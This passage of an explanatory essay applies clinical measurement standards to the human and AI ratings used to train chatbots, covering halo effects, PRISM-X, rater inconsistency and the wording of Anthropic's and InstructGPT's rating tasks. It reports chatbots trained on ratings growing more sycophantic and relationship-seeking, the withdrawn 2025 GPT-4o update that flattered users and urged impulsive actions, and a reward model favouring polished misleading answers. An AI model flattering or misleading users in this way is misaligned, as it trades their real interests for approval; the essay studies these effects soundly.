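| Accuracy by rating and accuracy by comparison | Quality | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Warmth by rating and warmth by comparison | Quality | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy by rating and warmth by rating | Method | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy by comparison and warmth by comparison | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy by rating and warmth by comparison | Neither | 0.15 | 0.40 |
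| Warmth by rating and accuracy by comparison | Neither | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The correlations in the first two rows should be high, because two measures of accuracy should agree however the developer asks for the ratings. The correlations in the other four rows should be lower. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomics, explains Campbell and Fiske's rules in more detail. One rule is that two measures of the same quality should correlate more strongly than measures of two different qualities that use the same method.

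The correlations in the halo column break this rule. Accuracy and warmth correlate at 0.75 when the same people rate both, while the two measures of accuracy correlate at only 0.45. That is barely above the 0.40 between scores that differ in both quality and method, so the scores contain little information specific to accuracy.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) includes a table like this for machine-written text. The qualities are coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the methods are expert ratings and two versions of an AI grader.

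Ratings of two qualities can correlate highly without a halo effect, because better chatbots may really improve on both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about raw correlations between scores for different aspects of an essay, so it measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for the expected scores. The result still depended heavily on which scores the model was fitted to. For the same human markers, the remaining correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to human and AI scores together. An experiment that changes only one of the two qualities gives a clearer answer.

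### Factual errors and confident wording

Hosking and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a 2023 study of what overall scores measure. They collected 900 texts, most of them written by four language models, in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. One group of paid raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained.

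Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall score, and the other four were too rare to test. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. One likely reason is that people can see a refusal at a glance but have to look up a fact.

For the halo test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different request. These responses should be no less factually accurate than usual, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked the responses as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. They did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, so the general impression influenced only some judgements. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion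 of a response and then expect to find errors in it. They suggest that precise instructions, examples and training could reduce the problem.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Paid raters looked for errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

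| Hidden instruction | Responses in which raters found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found fewer errors as the wording became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so the rise in the errors they found is uncertain. They also knew what they were testing and did not consider their labels strictly unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the gap between the two groups grows from about 5 percentage points to 22, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

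Confidently worded responses also received higher overall scores (correlation 0.68), but the correlation doesn't show whether confidence raised the scores or better responses sounded more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

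Models make far fewer of these errors now, so the percentages are out of date. But the effect also depends on readers, and recent experiments have found related effects. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge the logic of comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels influenced people's judgements, even though who wrote an argument has no bearing on whether it is fallacious. They had less influence on the judgements of language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

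Other evidence is more favourable to ratings. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) compared untrained readers' ratings of how helpful AI advice was with the researchers' scores for how well it served the person's goal. The correlation was 0.42, so the two measures overlapped but were far from identical. Random error must have lowered the correlation somewhat. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.70, the usual minimum, the correlation would be only 0.70 even if the underlying qualities matched perfectly.

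### What people rewarded in PRISM-X

Training a model on ratings can also show what they reflect, because the model should show more of whatever raters rewarded. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 models in 2023. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries.

Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues had trained a second copy on the pooled PRISM preferences, and a third with a method that also adapted it to each participant. The fourth received information about the participant in its instructions but had no extra training.

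Participants completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one message, picked the best of four replies and kept talking to all four models for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated each on a slider from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

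| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating compared with the original | Weekly price compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences and adapted to the participant | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given information about the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The two trained models also had 1.7 and 1.6 times the original model's odds of ranking first. Adapting to the individual added little benefit beyond training on everyone's preferences. The fourth model's poor result may be weak evidence about the leading commercial systems, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly simple instructions with open models.

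The methods put the models in the same order overall but agreed less well for individual participants. A participant's ratings and prices gave the same favourite model 72.3% of the time, and their ratings and rankings did so 68.8% of the time. Both figures are well above the 25% expected from random picks among four models, but the answers came from the same person minutes apart, so a first impression could have affected all of them. Agreement with behaviour, such as which model the participant wrote to first or how much they wrote, was only about 30–39%.

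Participants also judged how likely it was that each model knew their preferences and had adapted to them. They rated the model that had information about them 3.9 points lower on this than the original, which had none. The model trained on pooled preferences also had no information about the individual, yet they rated it 5.5 points higher than the original. In 79.4% of trials, participants chose the same first reply as the one they liked best and the most personalised. This looks like a halo effect, though Kirk and colleagues don't call it one. Another explanation is that the trained models' replies did suit people better, and that participants could judge only the result.

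#### Length, flattery and friendship

To find out what training had changed, Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 1 to 10 for several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher for specificity (concrete advice rather than platitudes). They were very slightly less willing to take a clear position. The grader gave similar scores when it repeated the task, which is evidence that it is reliable but not that it identifies sycophancy correctly.

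The trained models also wrote more, by 71 characters in the first reply and 297 over a whole conversation. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 57% higher odds that the participant chose it. After adjusting for length, the advantage of both trained models was considerably smaller, but the one adapted to the participant still had a significant advantage over the original.

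With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change that training produced in each trait gives a rough idea of how much each mattered: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. More than half of this total came from specificity, which few people would call a bias. The FDA accepts that factors other than the construct always have a small influence on scores, and asks whether they are strong enough to obscure it. By that standard, the PRISM-X ratings contain a good deal of useful information, along with some that a developer might not want to train on.

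These are associations, and some of the causation may be reversed. When a participant became more flattering in one turn, the model tended to become more flattering in the next, so people who already liked a model may have led it to flatter them more.

#### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether an AI could stand in for the participants, a test of criterion validity with the human judgements as the gold standard. GPT-4o played each participant, using their profile, and ranked the four models. Its overall results correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more, but this compares only four models. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time, not far above chance, when it held the conversations itself. A developer could reasonably use a simulation like this to rank models for a whole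 population, but it would be a poor substitute for asking a particular person.

### Thumbs-up votes and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

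The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI still considers these votes useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

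Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check on the training because it relied on much the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users vote for flattery, a model trained on their votes will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts their votes. In terms of the correlation table, OpenAI measured approval twice by similar methods and took the agreement as evidence of benefit. The expert testers provided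 a different method, and their result disagreed with the trial's.

The case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the votes, because OpenAI published no figures and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI thought the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. It has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when trials with users look good.

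### Whether a bias is really a preference

Many people like long, warm, agreeable responses, and calling that preference a bias can seem arrogant. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and someone who asks a chatbot about a bereavement may want warmth above all. PRISM-X asked participants to rate conversations according to their own preferences, so those who enjoyed flattery and rated it highly answered the question correctly.

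This reply is right about ratings as a measure of what people like. A developer who uses the same ratings to infer that a response did some good needs separate evidence that liking a response is linked to benefiting from it, as a company does under component H of the FDA's rationale.

The reply doesn't work for the confident wording in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, because they asked raters whether a response contained a factual error, and that question has a correct answer. A rater can like a confident style without wanting it to make them miss an error.

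Some apparent preferences are not firm. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdict was right, but it suggests that developers should check how stable a preference is before defending it as something people value.

Experiments could settle much of the dispute. A researcher could write two versions of a response with identical facts and advice, one flattering and one plain, and ask people which they prefer. She could then point out the flattery and ask again. If people still chose the flattering version, that would be evidence that they value flattery. If they switched, their first choice would look more like a mistake. To test the effect of length, she could add useful detail to one version and padding to another, since only a bias would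 make people prefer the padding.

People may later regret something they enjoyed, so the researcher could also ask the same users a month later whether the advice had helped and, where possible, check what they did. For the woman with the lump in her neck, the researcher would want to know whether it went down and, if it didn't, whether she saw a doctor. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI made people less considerate towards others and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. Their own experiment was too short to test for either effect.

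If people still preferred flattery after all this, a developer could no longer call that preference a measurement error, but it could still adopt a rule against flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy whether or not users like it. That standard is prescriptive, so ratings that only record what users enjoy are the wrong way to check whether a model meets it.

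People's stated wishes might also help check the ratings. In 2023, PRISM participants described in writing how they wanted AI to behave, and two years later 92% of those who returned agreed that their description still fitted. Researchers could check whether people who had asked for an impartial, businesslike assistant gave higher ratings to the model that acted like a friend. If they did, the developer would have two sincere but conflicting answers from the same person and would have to decide which to train on.

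## Whether ratings repeat (reliability)

If a rater scores a response 80 out of 100 today and 45 next week, a developer can't rely much on either score. When medical researchers repeat a questionnaire to check for this, they need evidence that the patients' health did not change in between. Developers have an easier task, because an AI response is the same text a week later. Any change in its score must come from the rater or the circumstances of the rating.

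### Agreement, stability and internal consistency

Researchers can check whether two raters agree about a response, and whether one rater gives the same answer on two occasions (stability). If a rater scores a response on several items, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness, researchers can also check how closely those scores correlate (internal consistency).

Good results on one of these don't guarantee good results on another. For example, if one rater always prefers the shorter response and another always prefers the longer, both are perfectly stable but they never agree. Instability does limit agreement, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out, because a rater who can't match her own earlier answers is unlikely to match anyone else's.

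Internal consistency is the easiest kind of reliability to measure because it takes only one sitting. *Quality of Measurement Properties in Patient Reported Outcomes* (van Knippenberg, Powell-Brett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 questionnaires for liver transplant patients and found that researchers had tested internal consistency more often than any other property. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them, so a halo effect raises alpha by strengthening those correlations. In the invented example of accuracy and warmth ratings, alpha would be 0.40 for the sound instrument and 0.86 for the one with a halo effect, so only the worse instrument would meet the usual minimum of 0.70. An overall choice is a single item, so it has no internal consistency to measure.

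### The coefficients and a worked case

For choices, the simplest statistic is the percentage of cases in which two raters agree. Kappa adjusts this for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an AI judge chose the same response as the majority of human raters 90% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.80. If the judge and the majority had both favoured the same chatbot's responses in 90% of cases, chance would have produced 82% agreement, and the same 90% agreement rate would give a kappa of only 0.44.

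For scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from real differences between responses. Two further formulas convert it into points on the scale:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + error variance)

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

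The standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score. The smallest detectable change is the difference between two scores that random error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Its formula includes √2 because both scores contain error. Under the COSMIN criteria that van Knippenberg and colleagues applied, an ICC above 0.70 is sufficient, and the smallest detectable change should be smaller than the smallest change that matters.

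Suppose raters score responses from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 and an ICC of 0.60. The standard error is 25 × √0.40, or 15.8 points, and the smallest detectable change is about 44 points. A developer could confidently rule out chance only if a rater's scores for two responses differed by almost half the scale.

The remedy is to average several raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the result for k raters whose errors are independent:

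reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging ratings from two raters raises reliability to 0.75, above the clinical minimum, and averaging six raises it to 0.90. With six raters, the smallest detectable change is still about 18 points, so even reliability that looks excellent may not be enough to distinguish two fairly similar responses.

A published coefficient therefore means little unless readers know how many ratings it averages. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of nine human raters. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, which is already very high. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, also distinguishes the reliability of pooled labels, which tends to rise with more raters, from agreement between raters, which does not.

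Pooled preferences can be very reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of advertisements placed in chatbot responses, repeatedly split them into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. Individuals could still disagree a lot, because an ICC of 0.20 between single ratings would produce a reliability of 0.97 when 150 ratings are averaged.

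### How often people agree and repeat themselves

In *TaP* (2025), by Jin, Shen and colleagues, three doctoral students chose the better of two responses, or declared a tie, for 300 prompts. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of the prompts. The paper gives 60–75% as the usual range in earlier preference work. If chance agreement is 50%, these ranges correspond to kappas of about 0.53–0.60 and 0.20–0.50, though allowing ties changes the chance rate somewhat. The responses came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many of the pairs may have been easy to judge.

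Stability is harder to study because people in the widely used preference datasets rarely rate the same response twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten of the 87 participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

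| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One response was much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One response was slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both groups | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the chance rate is 50%, repeating 68% of choices gives a kappa of 0.36. The true kappa is probably a little higher, because participants could also answer "about the same", which makes a chance match less likely. The margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. If the gap is real, developers lose useful information when they record "slightly better" and "much better" as the same choice. The overall repeat rate of 68.0% is close to the 68.8% match between ratings and rankings in PRISM-X.

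The memory study describes its reward model's accuracy of 72.8%, measured on strong preferences only, as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. The model may have more room to improve than this suggests, because a prediction has to match only one unstable answer, while a retest compares two. If people's answers vary independently between occasions, the best possible predictor would be right between 74% and 85% of the time. It would be 74% if people chose at random on some pairs and always gave the same answer on the rest, and 85% if all pairs were equally uncertain.

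### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a slider with hidden scores from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harm in requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

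| Dataset and analysis | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main result | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PRISM, robustness check | 43,933 | 24,138 | 54.9% |
| PluriHarms, main result | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

The two PRISM analyses use the same similarity threshold, so they should not differ this much. In the main results, the median PRISM rater was also inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and scores differed by 23.7 points on average. Both figures fit the larger pool much better than the smaller one. If 80% of pairs had been less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. The published row therefore seems to combine figures from two different sets of pairs.

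The larger pool may measure differences between responses rather than inconsistency in raters. As Kirk and colleagues describe it, PRISM showed each participant up to four responses to the same opening prompt and asked for a rating of each. Across 8,011 conversations, this alone would give up to about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. A participant who gave one response 85 and another 40 had judged the first to be better. The robustness check supports this explanation, because the share of pairs counted as inconsistent stays at 54–55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If differences between prompts were driving the scores apart, the share should fall as the prompts become more alike. It is therefore doubtful that a typical PRISM rater contradicted herself more than half the time, and 20% is the safer figure.

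The PluriHarms figure is also too high. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, which the paper's appendix counts as consistent. This leaves at most 134 inconsistent cases, again about 20% of the observations.

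#### The 44 identical repeats

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the same person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into their four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
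| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's criticism of people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

These cases show that scores for identical repeats can differ widely, but not how often they do. The researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 could be most of the repeats or a small minority.

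The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers considered the type of content, among other things, when they assigned the categories. They then treated it as support for those categories that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the kind of judgement that worries them most, perhaps because people repeat greetings more often than political questions. PRISM also showed responses side by side, so a plain greeting might have scored 50 because a livelier one appeared next to it.

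#### The framing test

The researchers judged three of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. For these pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, 16–30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. In the other four pairs, which differed in harm, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

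The averages show two different problems. For a pair of questions about security research, 22% of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would not remove that gap. Either the wording influenced people in the same direction, or they saw a real difference that the researchers did not. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to generalise from.

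A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little, and two of its results are hard to reconcile. It reports an average shift of 17.7 points between equivalent wordings, but only about 13% of participants (two people) changed any score by 15 points or more.

#### Consistent and inconsistent raters

The 13-point gap between consistent and inconsistent raters comes from comparing scores on prompts with the same theme, not from repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as her scores overall. Most raters had ratios below 1.

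Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. Another explanation is that the ratio measures how finely people distinguish between prompts. A rater who scores everything about child abuse near 100, however mild the request, will look consistent and have a high average. A rater who scores mild requests lower than severe ones will look less consistent and have a lower average, even if she would repeat every score exactly.

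The same doubt affects the finding that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent raters and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. It gives no total, so readers can't recalculate the percentage. If 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts, but the paper does not report that comparison.

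A developer could not easily screen out such raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The experiments give good reason to include repeated items in a feedback dataset, but they don't yet provide a dependable estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

### Splitting the error by source

From an ICC of 0.60, a developer can tell how much error there is, but not where it comes from. Generalizability theory divides the error among its sources, such as raters, occasions and the wording of the instructions given to a rater or AI judge. To estimate each source's share, the developer has to vary each one deliberately.

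In the worked case, the total variance is 625 (25 squared), of which 375 reflects real differences between responses and 250 is error. Suppose 120 of the error comes from raters' lasting disagreements about particular responses, 50 from the wording, and 80 from changes between occasions and anything unexplained. Collecting several ratings divides the first part by the number of raters, the second by the number of wordings and the third by the number of ratings. The table compares four ways to collect six ratings of each response.

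| Design | Rater error | Wording error | Occasion error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, six occasions, one wording | 120 | 50 | 13 | 0.67 |
| Six raters, one wording | 20 | 50 | 13 | 0.82 |
| Six raters, three wordings | 20 | 17 | 13 | 0.88 |
| Six raters, six wordings | 20 | 8 | 13 | 0.90 |

The Spearman-Brown prediction of 0.90 holds only if all three kinds of error vary independently across the six ratings. If all six use the same instructions, as in most data collection, reliability is 0.82, and the developer can't detect the shortfall because the effect of the wording looks like a real difference between responses. Asking the same person for all six ratings is the least efficient choice.

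In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies the method to simulated AI ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models score each request five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated scores from a single model and version have a reliability of 0.91–0.94. When differences between models and versions count as error, the reliability of a single score falls to 0.74. Five scores from the same model and version raise this only to 0.78, whereas four scores spread over two models and two versions raise it to 0.88. Three simulated human raters have a reliability of 0.69 individually and 0.87 when averaged. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method rather than the behaviour of real judges.

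The method needs enough raters and wordings to give useful estimates. With three models, the 95% interval for the variance due to some models giving higher scores than others runs from 0.02 to 4.1, which is too wide to use for planning. A rater's tendency to give high scores matters when a developer compares scores from different people, but not when one person chooses between two responses, because it raises both scores equally.

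### Whether noise averages out

A developer might reply that unreliable individual ratings don't matter at scale, because a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons can still learn the pattern behind them.

This is right if errors are independent, and the extra data needed is modest. If people choose the response they prefer 80% of the time and slip otherwise, they will repeat 68% of their choices, the rate in the memory study. A 20% slip rate shrinks a small difference between responses to 60% of its true size, so the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect it. Collecting them may well be cheaper than finding more careful raters.

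Errors that favour one direction do not cancel. Suppose response A is really 4 points better than response B, but B is longer, and raters add an average of 6 points for its length. Each score also has the random error of 15.8 points from the worked case. Each rater chooses the response she scores higher.

| Number of raters | Majority picks B, no length bias | Majority picks B, with length bias |
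|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% |
| 101 | 7% | 76% |
| 1,001 | Almost 0% | 99% |

Adding raters makes the verdict nearly certain to be right without the bias, or wrong with it. Repeated surveys would agree more in either case, so their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that a wrong verdict is right.

Current practice includes corrections for length and other known biases. These corrections work for biases that somebody has identified and measured. Nobody can detect the rest from the scores alone, because a bias that all raters share produces no disagreement.

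### High agreement without validity

High agreement among AI judges does not prove that their ratings are accurate. The AI judges that Jin and colleagues used mostly agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, compared with 77–80% for the students. One student agreed with an AI judge on 90% of pairs, more often than with either fellow student. This could be simply because the AI judge makes fewer random errors, since two people who both make occasional errors will disagree with each other more often than either does with a more consistent judge. But models trained on similar data may also share mistakes, which would produce equally high agreement.

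*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared repeated judgements of research papers by people and by an AI model. The model's judgements varied less from one repeat to the next, but the researchers warn that it may have been reproducing the same systematic bias each time.

Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into the simulated AI scores to see which checks would find it. The combined AI scores correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and the two averages were almost identical. By the usual standards, the AI judges agreed with the human raters at least as well as the human raters agreed with one another. But for each standard deviation of extra length, the AI scores rose 0.23 points relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. The reliability analysis counted this bias as real variation between responses, which made the scores look more reliable.

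Kishore found the bias only by testing whether length predicted the difference between AI and human scores. Because human scores were the standard, that test would miss any preference for length that the human raters shared.

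## Question wording and instructions

Raters on a project usually read the same question, so if its wording misleads them, many may make the same mistake, and collecting more ratings won't reveal it. Developers of patient-reported outcome measures look for such problems before relying on any scores, mainly by asking respondents what they thought each question meant.

### How clinical developers test a question

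In cognitive interviews, researchers compare respondents' understanding of each item with the meaning the developer wrote down beforehand. For *AUGS-PERFORM*, a questionnaire about the quality of care for prolapse, patients filled in a paper draft while on the phone to an interviewer, marked any items they found hard, and then explained particular answers. Interviewers asked, for example, "What do you think this question is asking in your own words?"

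Researchers also need a rule for when to act on problems found in interviews. In *Use of Cognitive Interviews to Adapt PROMIS Measurement Items for Spanish Speakers*, a study of people living with HIV, the team reviewed an item's wording if more than one person had trouble with it or misunderstood it. With 20 interviews, this rule would almost certainly flag an item that 30% of respondents misread, but would have only a 61% chance of flagging one that 10% misread. A small round of interviews can therefore miss rarer misunderstandings.

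Interviews can change a questionnaire a great deal. In *Development and validation of Gaucher disease type 1 (GD1)-specific patient-reported outcome measures*, researchers interviewed 23 patients with this inherited disease about a 30-item draft. They then removed five irrelevant items, added six, and gave most questions a recall period of a month or a week.

Interviews can also find errors that statistics might miss. Four items in the Chinese version of a general health questionnaire contained a phrase meaning "difficult to complete". According to *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the PROMIS-29 profile*, older people tended to overlook the negative meaning, so their answers made no sense. Someone who misread all four items the same way would still have answered consistently, so internal consistency could have been high. The researchers reworded the items positively and reversed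 the scoring.

Some faults in a questionnaire are visible without interviews. The FDA's 2022 guidance on finding out what matters to patients warns against double-barrelled questions, which cover two things at once. Its example is "How embarrassed and self-conscious have you been because of your condition?" A patient who is embarrassed but not self-conscious has no accurate answer, so the FDA suggests two separate questions. It also discourages leading questions and double negatives, and warns that earlier questions can influence answers to later ones.

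A developer who revises a questionnaire has to judge whether it is still the same instrument. The FDA lists changes to the recall period, instructions, wording and order of items among those that may create a new measure, depending on how extensive they are. It considers some changes harmless, such as moving from several questions on a sheet of paper to one question per screen on a tablet.

### Two published feedback tasks

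*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected a widely used set of comparisons. Raters chatted with a model about any task they liked and chose the better of two responses at each turn. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the equivalent work for InstructGPT. About 80% of the requests in that reward model's training data came from OpenAI's customers. The table lists some of the wording that a developer of patient-reported outcome measures would probably question.

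| Task | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Choose the "more helpful and honest" response | Double-barrelled: one response may be more helpful and the other more honest |
| Anthropic | A "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help | Adds two vague qualities without saying how much each counts |
| Anthropic | Helpful as "a friend or subject-expert" would be | A friend might reassure someone with a lump in her neck, while a doctor might ask about night sweats |
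| InstructGPT | "Which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" | Shifts from the user's needs to the rater's own taste |
| InstructGPT | "Encourages or fails to discourage violence/abuse/terrorism/self-harm" | A "yes" doesn't show which of eight possible faults the rater found |

Anthropic's longer instructions resolved extreme conflicts between helpfulness and honesty. For example, raters were never to reward a model for inventing a flight price when a user asked for one. The instructions did not explain how to weigh a small inaccuracy against much more useful advice. Anthropic also told raters to check facts and distrust web links, but Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking, and raters often preferred responses with broken links.

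The reward model seems to have learned something similar. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, it chose a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. The double-barrelled question may have contributed, but Anthropic's researchers had written at least the worst of these misleading answers, and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models.

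InstructGPT's instructions left it less clear whom a response should be better for. Raters were to follow the user's intention, but when two similarly helpful responses were harmful in different ways, they were to consider the people most affected in the real world. In borderline cases, they were to imagine receiving the response themselves. If a landlord asks for a letter telling a tenant to leave, the landlord, the tenant and the rater might each prefer a different letter.

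Both projects also changed their instructions. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Developers of clinical questionnaires would probably treat the two sets of instructions as separate instruments. The evaluation could still show whether the model met the stricter standard, but it tested less directly whether the model had learned what the training ratings rewarded. Anthropic sent its roughly 30 regular raters extra advice partway through, including a suggestion to treat factual errors as harmful, so the same error could count against honesty in one task and as harm in the other.

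Raters for InstructGPT initially judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the response. OpenAI replaced the item with narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group. A developer of patient-reported outcome measures might have recommended the same change.

Bai and colleagues had reasonable grounds for their looser approach. They wanted to test training methods rather than define helpfulness, and hoped that varied opinions from many raters would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That would justify asking for raters' own views, but the instructions also set firm rules about facts, links and politeness, so raters' choices mix opinion with rule-following. Both tasks date from 2022, and developers may write much better instructions now.

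### One question rewritten

Here is a possible replacement for "choose the more helpful and honest response", intended for raters who judge replies to other people's requests for advice:

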